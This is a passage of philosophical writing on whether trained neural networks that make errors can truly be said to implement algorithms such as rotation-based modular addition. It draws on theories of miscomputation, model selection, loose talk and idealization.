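In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's competence, their knowledge of a language, from their performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Most English speakers stumble over "The cheese the rat the cat chased ate was old", although it is grammatical. Linguists attribute the difficulty to limited memory, not to a missing rule, partly because people can work the sentence out with a pencil and enough time. Similarly, a tired child who forgets to carry still knows how to add in columns.

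A network with fixed weights doesn't get tired, but researchers can look for a similar division inside it. Suppose that for 8 + 9 the middle layer of the digit network contains the value 17, and a later layer reduces everything above 15 to 15. Bypassing the later layer would then give the right answer. Here one part of the network adds without exception, so the claim that this part implements addition is true even by the strict definition. The whole network still implements $M^*$, which includes addition as one of its steps.

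Suppose instead that the middle layer already contains 15 and the right sum appears nowhere in the network. Then nothing supports the claim that the network can add 8 and 9 but fails to output the sum.

The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied is closer to the case with a hidden right answer, because removing the parts of its scores that didn't fit the rotation algorithm improved its performance.

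Errors can also show that a competence is narrower than it seemed. Geiger and colleagues imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and who can compare the results. If the child could tell up from down but failed the same task with arrows instead of faces, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the original test hadn't tested the general ability. By the same reasoning, a digit network that never contains a sum above 15 is competent only at sums up to 15.

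### Miscomputation

Philosophers of computation call it "miscomputation" when a system computes, but wrongly. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that any good theory of physical computation must explain how this is possible. He lists five standards by which people may judge a system: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, the machine the manufacturer built, the program, and the instructions for use. These standards can conflict. The eight-digit calculator may match its blueprint but not do what its designer intended, or the user may be at fault for typing in numbers that are too large.

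In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classify such errors by the level of description at which they arise, and conclude that malfunction is only one type. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that none of them are errors in the computation itself, because a bad design or program is a person's fault and a machine whose battery dies isn't computing at all.

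A damaged machine that still produces outputs is the difficult case for Dewhurst. An AND gate might receive 0 or 5 volts on each of two wires and switch on when the total is above 7 volts, which requires both inputs. If damage lowers the threshold to 3 volts, one input is enough, and the gate computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned but denies that it computes AND badly, because it now correctly follows a different rule, the one its new physical structure embodies.

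Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, defends the concept by arguing that a system's physical structure determines what it computes, while something outside the system, such as a designer's intentions, its evolutionary history or its role in a larger system, determines what it should compute. A system miscomputes when the two differ. Tucker allows that a device may be subject to conflicting standards. If one team wants the digit network for bookkeeping and another for a game in which scores stop at 15, the answer 15 to 8 + 9 is wrong for the bookkeepers but right for the players.

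Tucker criticizes Piccinini for letting a system's purpose help determine what it actually computes. Suppose three devices are all meant to output a low voltage when both inputs are low. One does so, another outputs 9 volts, and the third is so badly broken that it outputs nothing. They share a purpose, but the first two seem to compute different functions and the third doesn't seem to compute at all.

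Dewhurst and Tucker disagree mainly about the word "miscomputation". Both would say that the damaged gate computes OR, and Dewhurst grants that a mismatch between what a system does and what it should do explains the cases people usually call miscomputations. Neither position supports the claim that a network with errors implements $M$. On Tucker's view, a network that runs $M$ badly is running $M^*$ when it should run $M$. The strict answer of Geiger and colleagues therefore still stands, and the remaining question is whether anything makes $M$ the algorithm a trained network should run.

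### Where a standard for networks could come from

Training compares a network's outputs with desired ones, so it supplies a kind of standard. If the training data for the digit network included 8 + 9 = 17, its answer of 15 is wrong by that standard. But if the data contained no sums above 15, addition and addition capped at 15 fit them equally well. Feser, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, makes the same objection to the idea that natural selection determines which program a brain is running. He argues that for any program selection might have favoured, there is another with equal survival value.

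The training objective also scores only the answers. Column addition and counting satisfy it equally well, so it is grounds for calling 15 a wrong answer but not for calling it a badly executed step of column addition. For a language model, which learns to predict text, even the standard for answers is doubtful, because the best prediction may be a common human mistake. The calculator has no training objective, so any standard for it must come from elsewhere.

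For the calculator, an obvious source of the standard for a right answer is its designer. The answer 10,000,000 is wrong if the designer wanted ordinary sums, but right if the designer wanted a counter that starts again from zero, like the mileage counter in an old car. The designers of a trained network usually have intentions about its task but not its method. Alpaca's designers wanted it to follow instructions, and Wu and colleagues proposed the two-check algorithm only after it was trained, as a hypothesis about how Alpaca works.

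This difference matters because a specification and a hypothesis play opposite roles. *Computational Intention* examines which of two related things in computer science, such as a specification and a program, governs the other. A program that departs from its specification is wrong, but if Alpaca departs from a researcher's hypothesis about it, the hypothesis is wrong. Some networks are exceptions. Sun and Toneva trained list-checking networks to follow a particular procedure, so a departure from that procedure is an error by the researchers' own standard.

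Geiger and colleagues cite the philosopher Cameron Buckner for the suggestion that later correction could supply the standard. No process corrects the calculator, so on this view 10,000,000 isn't an error unless the user who notices it counts as part of the system. Training may correct the digit network if the data include sums of 16 or more, because gradient descent then pushes its answers towards the right ones. Once training stops, so does the correction, though the weights are the same as they were a moment before. It would be strange if the algorithm the network was running badly depended on whether someone had switched off training.

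Correcting the errors may also produce a different algorithm. Training could fix the digit network by storing separate answers for the six pairs it gets wrong. All the answers would be right, but the network would be no closer to using one method for every sum. Researchers can check whether this happens by continuing the training and examining which mechanism develops. In the modular addition networks, further training removed memorized answers and left the rotation mechanism. That kind of result supports treating $M$ as the ideal.

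Of these standards, only simplicity could single out a method without help from a designer or trainer. Kripke considered the suggestion that a person means multiplication because it is the simplest function that fits their answers. He objected that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that using a human measure risks circularity because people would have to interpret that measure too. Burgess asks whether Kripke could answer followers of David Lewis, who appeal to divisions in nature that don't depend on people, though Burgess himself finds the idea hard to believe.

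Which algorithm is simpler can depend on whether we compare rules or mechanisms. The calculator's $M$ is the simpler rule, because "add the numbers" is shorter than "add the numbers modulo 100,000,000", but its $M^*$ is the simpler mechanism, because a machine with eight columns is simpler to build than one that can always add another. For the digit network, simplicity does favour $M$, since addition is simpler than addition with a ceiling, but this doesn't make 15 an error. The Moon's real path is also more complicated than the one in Giere's two-particle model, and we don't count the difference as a mistake by the Moon. Simplicity can justify using $M$ as an idealization of a network, but saying that the network has failed needs some further justification.

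For most trained networks, then, we have a good standard for judging answers but no independent standard for judging the steps that produce them. The standard for answers may still be enough to show that an internal state misrepresents something. Suppose a state in Alpaca normally depends on whether the price is above the lower limit, but on one prompt it has the value for "below" when the price is above. If replacing that value with the one for "above" corrects a wrong answer, there is good reason to say that the state misrepresented the price. The correct answer provides the standard, and the intervention shows where the error arose. If no such replacement can fix an error, that error doesn't support this conclusion.

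### When an amendment is only a list

$M^*$ always fits the known errors at least as well as $M$, so fit alone can't show that $M$ is the better explanation. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that simplicity matters because it affects predictions. A complicated model can adapt to accidents in the data, and these accidents won't recur in new data. They used a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is

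$$\ln L - k$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed results when its adjustable numbers have their best values, and $k$ is how many adjustable numbers it has. A higher score is better, and each additional number costs one point.

Suppose a network gets 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen sums wrong. The simplest account is that it adds, with the same chance of error on every sum. One amended account allows a different chance of error when the first number is odd. The network makes 11 errors on the 500 sums of that kind and 9 on the other 500. Another amended account allows a different chance of error when the sum needs two carries. The network makes 18 errors on the 200 sums of that kind and only 2 on the other 800.

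| Account of the errors | $\ln L$ | $k$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance on every sum | −98.0 | 1 | −99.0 |
| Different chance if the first number is odd | −97.9 | 2 | −99.9 |
| Different chance if the sum needs two carries | −74.5 | 2 | −76.5 |

Both amendments improve the fit. The odd-number amendment improves it so little that it will probably make predictions on new data slightly worse. The carry amendment improves it more than enough to justify the extra parameter, and it also suggests where in the network to look for the cause.

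A third amendment would list the 20 sums the network got wrong and give the correct answer for all others. This version of $M^*$ fits the 1,000 results perfectly, but on new sums it predicts the same answers as plain addition. If the sums came from a million possible ones, the next 1,000 will contain about 20 errors, and almost none of them will be on the list.

Even when researchers can test every input, leaving no new ones to predict, they can still compare how much each amendment has to specify. The digit network with a ceiling is wrong on six of the 100 pairs, as is the network described earlier whose answers are one too high for six scattered pairs. Identifying the scattered pairs takes about 30 yes-or-no choices, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six pairs from 100. Choosing the ceiling takes about four, because there are only 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. These counts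 depend on the vocabulary, as in Miller's weather example, but only a very contrived vocabulary would reverse a difference this large.

An amendment is merely a list of exceptions if knowing some of them doesn't help to predict the rest. The scattered errors form such a list, because knowing five of them doesn't help to find the sixth. But someone who knows that the network with a ceiling answers 15 to 7 + 9, 8 + 8 and 9 + 9 can guess that it also answers 15 to 8 + 9. The combined algorithms for GPT-2 small may be close to such lists.

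$M^*$, which adds the ceiling, therefore explains the digit network's answers better than plain addition does. For the network with scattered errors, $M$ together with the error rate is the better explanation, even though only $M^*$ predicts every answer correctly. The same may hold for the network that Geiger and colleagues imagined, whose single exception follows no pattern.

Interventions can change this verdict. If removing one small group of units corrected all six scattered errors, the errors would have a common cause, and an account that included it would explain them rather than just list them, even if the six pairs looked random. If each error had its own cause, the list would describe the network accurately but explain very little. If such exceptions covered most of the inputs, as they might in a network that adds using a collection of heuristics, there would be little reason to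 start the description from $M$.

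## Can an inexact claim still be true on a looser or non-literal reading?

By the strict definition, a network that sometimes departs from an algorithm implements an amended algorithm instead. Researchers still use the simple names. Someone who says "this network adds by rotation" may reply to a critic that the claim wasn't meant to be exact. They could mean that they were speaking loosely, that the network resembles the algorithm closely enough, or that the sentence is false but helps people understand the network.

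Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113. The rotation formula leaves 5 percent of the variance in its final scores unexplained, and 79 of the transformer's 512 middle units don't fit the account well. The claim that the network implements the rotation algorithm is therefore false if it means that the network computes exactly what the algorithm computes.

### Rough statements

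In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin called "France is hexagonal" a rough description, not a true or false one. He thought it was good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He had a similar view of "Lord Raglan won the battle of Alma", which is an exaggeration because Raglan's orders never reached some of his subordinates. That sentence may be fine in a school book, but not as grounds for giving Raglan a medal.

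If Austin is right, the argument from inexact match reaches the wrong conclusion, because claims of implementation are rough rather than false. But this leaves open how rough a claim may be. David Lewis held in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979) that a conversation's standards of precision can change as people talk. If someone says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standards are low, and "France is hexagonal" is true enough too. If someone points out the differences between Italy and a boot, the standards rise and "France is hexagonal" is no longer acceptable.

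Lewis used this idea to answer Peter Unger, who had argued that hardly anything is flat because nothing can be flatter than a flat surface, and almost any surface has a flatter one. Lewis replied that making this comparison raises the standards for what counts as flat. The pavement then no longer counts as flat, but "the pavement is flat" was still true enough when someone said it earlier. A critic may be raising the standards in the same way by arguing that no trained network implements a known algorithm because they all make small errors. Lewis noticed that people find it easier to raise standards than to lower them, so the critic may seem to win even if the original claim was acceptable in its context.

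Lewis acknowledged that valid reasoning from loose claims that are true enough can lead to a conclusion that isn't. For example, Alpaca gets about 15 percent of price questions wrong, but the claim that it implements the two-check algorithm implies that it gets them all right, because the algorithm does. A defender can avoid this false conclusion by saying that Alpaca gives the algorithm's answer to about 85 percent of prompts, but this replaces the loose claim with a more exact one.

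### Does "implements" tolerate rounding?

Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, took a stricter view than Lewis. He held that if Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is literally false but close enough to the truth for most purposes. *The Dynamics of Loose Talk* describes a tempting alternative, in which "9 o'clock" has a second meaning that covers the time from 8:55 to 9:05, so a loose sentence can be literally true.

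Lasersohn argues against building such tolerance into a sentence's meaning, because people can't comfortably admit the exceptions while asserting the sentence. We can say "the townspeople are asleep" when one or two are still up. But "although the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" sounds contradictory, while "although more or less all the townspeople are asleep, some of them are awake" does not.

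"This network implements column addition, although it gets a few sums wrong" sounds acceptable, but "This network implements column addition, although it never carries" sounds contradictory. By this test, a network can implement an algorithm even if it occasionally fails to carry out the steps, but not if it uses the wrong steps.

The phrase "adds by rotation" may allow even more inexactness. "Ann cycles to work" can be literally true even if she takes the bus when it snows, because it describes what she usually does. A sailor whose compass is two degrees out still literally steers by compass, because the phrase names a method without specifying its accuracy. Similarly, a network could literally add by rotation even if it made some errors and its scores were slightly off. However, ordinary usage doesn't settle the meaning of a technical term. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition of implementation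 as exact causal abstraction, a single exception makes the claim false.

Denials are also evidence about what such claims mean. Feucht and colleagues' experiments suggest that Llama does not find the month six months after August by rotating around a circle of twelve months. If "rotating" required an exact match, the same denial would be true of almost any trained network, and nobody would need experiments to show it. The denial is informative because it means that Llama's method does not even approximate that rotation.

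Lasersohn's theory doesn't explain this well. Dinges (2023), in *Absolute gradable adjectives and loose talk*, points out that on this theory a sentence used loosely can never convey more than its literal meaning. But "Lena didn't arrive at 3pm" usually conveys that she didn't arrive at 3:01 either, which goes beyond its literal meaning. Similarly, "the stick is bent" conveys that the stick is noticeably bent, although on a widely held view it literally means only that the stick isn't perfectly straight.

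Dinges prefers a revised version of a theory by Daniel Hoek. Hoek thinks that when someone says Hannah is 6 foot 2, people talk as if her height were an exact number of inches. The question is then which number is nearest, and the sentence conveys that her height is within half an inch of 6 foot 2.

On this account, someone who says a network "adds by rotation" talks as if it used one of the algorithms under discussion, and conveys that rotation is the nearest of them. But a list of known algorithms may leave out the right one, whereas a scale in inches has a nearest mark for every height. Before anyone had thought of the Pizza, rotation could have seemed the nearest algorithm even for Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention.

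### Truth about a subject matter

In *Aboutness* (2014), the philosopher Stephen Yablo offered a way to identify what is true in a false sentence. A sentence is true about a subject matter if it is true in some possible situation that matches the actual one with respect to that subject matter. For example, someone who doubts that numbers exist can still accept that "the number of planets is eight" is true about the planets. The planets would be the same if numbers did exist, and the sentence would then be true.

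This makes it easy for a claim to be true about a narrow subject matter. "This network adds by rotation" is true about the network's answers, because a network that adds by rotation could give the same answers, but "this network adds by counting" is also true about them for the same reason. If the subject matter includes every weight and activation, the rotation claim is true about it only if the network literally adds by rotation. A more useful subject matter might be how the answers change when someone removes or swaps the circles, since a network that counted would respond differently.

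The purpose of a conversation determines which errors matter, and a small error can matter a lot. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep, who can ignore a few insomniacs at home but can't ignore a few lookouts who are still awake.

Suppose researchers want to know why Nanda and colleagues' network can add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. For their purposes, the loose claim that it adds by rotation would be false if the rotation mechanism worked only on the training pairs and something else produced the other answers. It would be false even if the great majority of pairs were training pairs and the rotation formula fitted the network very well on average. The 79 units that don't fit the account matter to these researchers only if they help produce the answers to new pairs.

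### Implementation as resemblance

In *Implementation as Resemblance* (2021), André Curtis-Trudel suggests that inexactness is part of implementation itself, because a physical system computes to the extent that it resembles a computational architecture. An architecture is a kind of blueprint that may specify a system's physical parts, the patterns its states follow, and what those states represent. The machine Alan Turing described in 1936, for instance, has a tape divided into squares and a head that reads and writes symbols on it.

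Curtis-Trudel's account draws on Weisberg's measure of similarity, but the formula in his 2020 draft subtracts mismatches instead of dividing by the total. If $F_C$ is the set of features that the architecture specifies and $F_P$ is the set that the physical system has, both taken from a chosen list, the degree of resemblance is

$$|F_C \cap F_P| - |F_C \setminus F_P| - |F_P \setminus F_C|$$

The first term counts the shared features, the second those that only the architecture has, and the third those that only the system has. Suppose a researcher compares the rotation algorithm with a Pizza network:

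| Feature | Rotation algorithm | Pizza network |
|---|---|---|
| Places numbers on circles | yes | yes |
| Combines several frequencies | yes | yes |
| Gives the right answer the highest total score | yes | yes |
| Multiplies one input's coordinates by the other's | yes | no |
| Each main circle scores the right answer equally, however far apart the inputs are | yes | no |
| Takes the midpoint between the inputs' points | no | yes |

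The Pizza network scores $3 - 2 - 1 = 0$, while a perfect match would score 5. If the researcher lists only the first three features, the network scores 3, which is then the score for a perfect match.

Curtis-Trudel points out that computer scientists talk about better and worse implementations of an architecture, which suggests that implementation comes in degrees. He thinks requiring perfect resemblance would be too strict, but accepting a low degree of resemblance would mean that almost everything computes. He therefore requires a "sufficiently high" degree, and admits that this is a placeholder for a theory nobody has worked out yet.

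No single cutoff would suit every algorithm, because the formula tends to give higher scores when the blueprint lists more features. A system that perfectly matches a five-feature blueprint scores 5, but a system that shares 20 features with a longer blueprint and differs in 10 others scores 10.

If researchers choose the features and the cutoff, their interests determine only what the claim of implementation means, as in Giere's account. Once a researcher has stated both, the claim can turn out to be false. Implementation can still seem to depend on researchers' interests, because one researcher can say that the Pizza network adds by rotation and another can deny it, even though they agree about everything the network does.

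In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel (2024) argues that implementation might not be trivial even if every physical system implemented every computational model, because claims about what a system computes are relative and depend on context. Claims about speed are also relative, but they can still be false. A passenger seated on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat but not relative to the track.

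The resemblance account would also answer Putnam's argument about the rock, since most objects have no tape or read/write head and so don't resemble Turing's machine. Curtis-Trudel thinks this is better than defining computation mathematically and then adding causal requirements to rule out the rock. He argues that if computation were purely mathematical, it would be hard to explain why those requirements should apply.

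His answer is less helpful for neural networks, because adding by rotation doesn't require any particular material. Very different objects can carry out the same computation, and Ned Block's example is an AND gate made of mice, string and cheese. Curtis-Trudel allows for such cases by giving the physical features zero weight and counting only the patterns, but the physical features excluded the rock. He acknowledges that his answer depends on which features one chooses. For networks, the chosen features would have to include how the parts affect one another, and researchers would still need to restrict the alignment map.

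Michael Rescorla defends a more literal view in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* (2014). He holds that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, which requires the system to move reliably between computational states as the model's instructions specify. "Reliably" seems to allow occasional failures, so this condition may be weaker than exact causal abstraction. His view is close to one version of the resemblance account. Curtis-Trudel allows that an architecture may itself be a description, and the degree of resemblance is then how well the architecture describes the system.

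On the resemblance reading, "this network adds by rotation" is false if the network's score falls below the stated cutoff. With all six features in the table and a cutoff of 3, the claim would be false of Nanda and colleagues' network if further tests showed that the network took midpoints and didn't multiply coordinates. Even with all the other features of the rotation algorithm, it would score only $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$. A few misfitting units would not lower its score, because none of the listed features concerns them.

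### Falsehoods that help people understand

One can also admit that the claim is false but argue that it helps people understand the network. The philosopher Catherine Elgin makes a similar argument about the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up almost no space and don't attract one another. No such molecules exist, but someone who learns the law understands gases better.

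Angela Potochnik discusses a more extreme example. A vampire bat must feed every night, and bats that have found food regurgitate blood for those that haven't. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve by treating it as a repeated game between two bats, in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes infinitely many bats that reproduce asexually. Potochnik argues that these false assumptions are necessary because they remove other influences on evolution that would hide the benefit of returning favours.

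In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends LIME and other methods that explain a network's decision with a simpler model. In one case, LIME showed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Critics object that a simple model that works differently from the network, and sometimes gives different answers, is only a rationalization. Fleisher replies that scientific idealizations have both of these faults and still provide understanding.

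He lists three signs that a false model is a useful idealization and not just a mistake:

- It makes a complicated system simple enough to understand.
- It shows which factors make little difference by leaving them out or setting them to zero.
- It draws attention to the causal pattern that people want to understand.

These signs are not proof. As Fleisher concedes, anyone can make up a simple falsehood, so a model should also make good predictions. He also notes that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same decision.

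The rotation account of Nanda and colleagues' network does well by these standards. It leaves out the parts of the scores that don't fit the formula, but the network doesn't need those parts to get its answers right. By contrast, Claude's description of its own addition as carrying a 1 is simple and would predict the right sums, but it points to the wrong process.

The falsehoods themselves may not provide the understanding. The gas law is informative because the forces between molecules make little difference in ordinary conditions, and the bat model is informative because returning favours benefits the bats. Potochnik could reply that we wouldn't see the pattern without the false assumptions. Even then, the pattern has to exist, so this defence still requires something about the target to be true.

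Fleisher's defence of LIME is also too weak to support a claim of implementation. LIME can show that snow influenced a decision without showing how the network got from the snow to its answer. By the same reasoning, the rotation algorithm could help explain a network's answers even if the network used another method. This would justify using the algorithm as a model, but not saying that the network implements it.

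### Brains and networks

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, argues in *The Brain Abstracted* (2024) against taking computational models of the brain literally. Brains are so complicated that scientists have to simplify them, and one way is to compare the brain to a computer, which lets scientists leave out much of the brain's chemistry and biology. Chirimuuta regards the comparison as a useful analogy, but she doesn't think a model's success shows that the brain is a computer. The patterns such models describe depend partly on how scientists have simplified the brain.

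Her argument doesn't carry over directly to neural networks. Networks literally compute, because engineers build them to multiply and add numbers, and computers carry out those operations. Geiger and colleagues also note that researchers' access to a network is limited only by how much computation their tools require, so researchers can check what a simplified account leaves out.

A network literally multiplies and adds, but that doesn't settle whether it literally adds by rotation. The weights specify every multiplication but not which groups of activations count as an angle. Nobody can understand seven billion weights by reading them, so researchers have to simplify networks too, although they can measure what a simplification loses.

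Researchers disagree about whether the patterns they find depend on their own choices. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network's learned structure already contains an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Tools that search for features find more or fewer depending on the researchers' settings, which people often see as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues instead think different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception.

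Interventions limit how much can depend on the researcher, who may choose to describe a network in terms of circles but doesn't control how removing them affects its answers. In Nanda and colleagues' network, removing the ten directions that carry the rotated angles made the loss worse than guessing would. Chirimuuta's caution applies more strongly to language models, because their weights serve many tasks at once, so treating addition as a separate process is already a simplification. Describing a small network that only adds doesn't require this simplification.

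If "this network adds by rotation" is a useful falsehood, a mismatch can't refute it, because nobody claims that it is true. But experiments can refute the claim that it helps people understand the network. For example, someone who thinks that Llama rotates around a circle of months will correctly predict that it answers "February" when asked which month is six months after August. But they will also expect any two questions about months with the same answer to produce the same internal result. Feucht and colleagues' experiments suggest that such questions often don't, so the false account misleads people about how Llama finds the answer.
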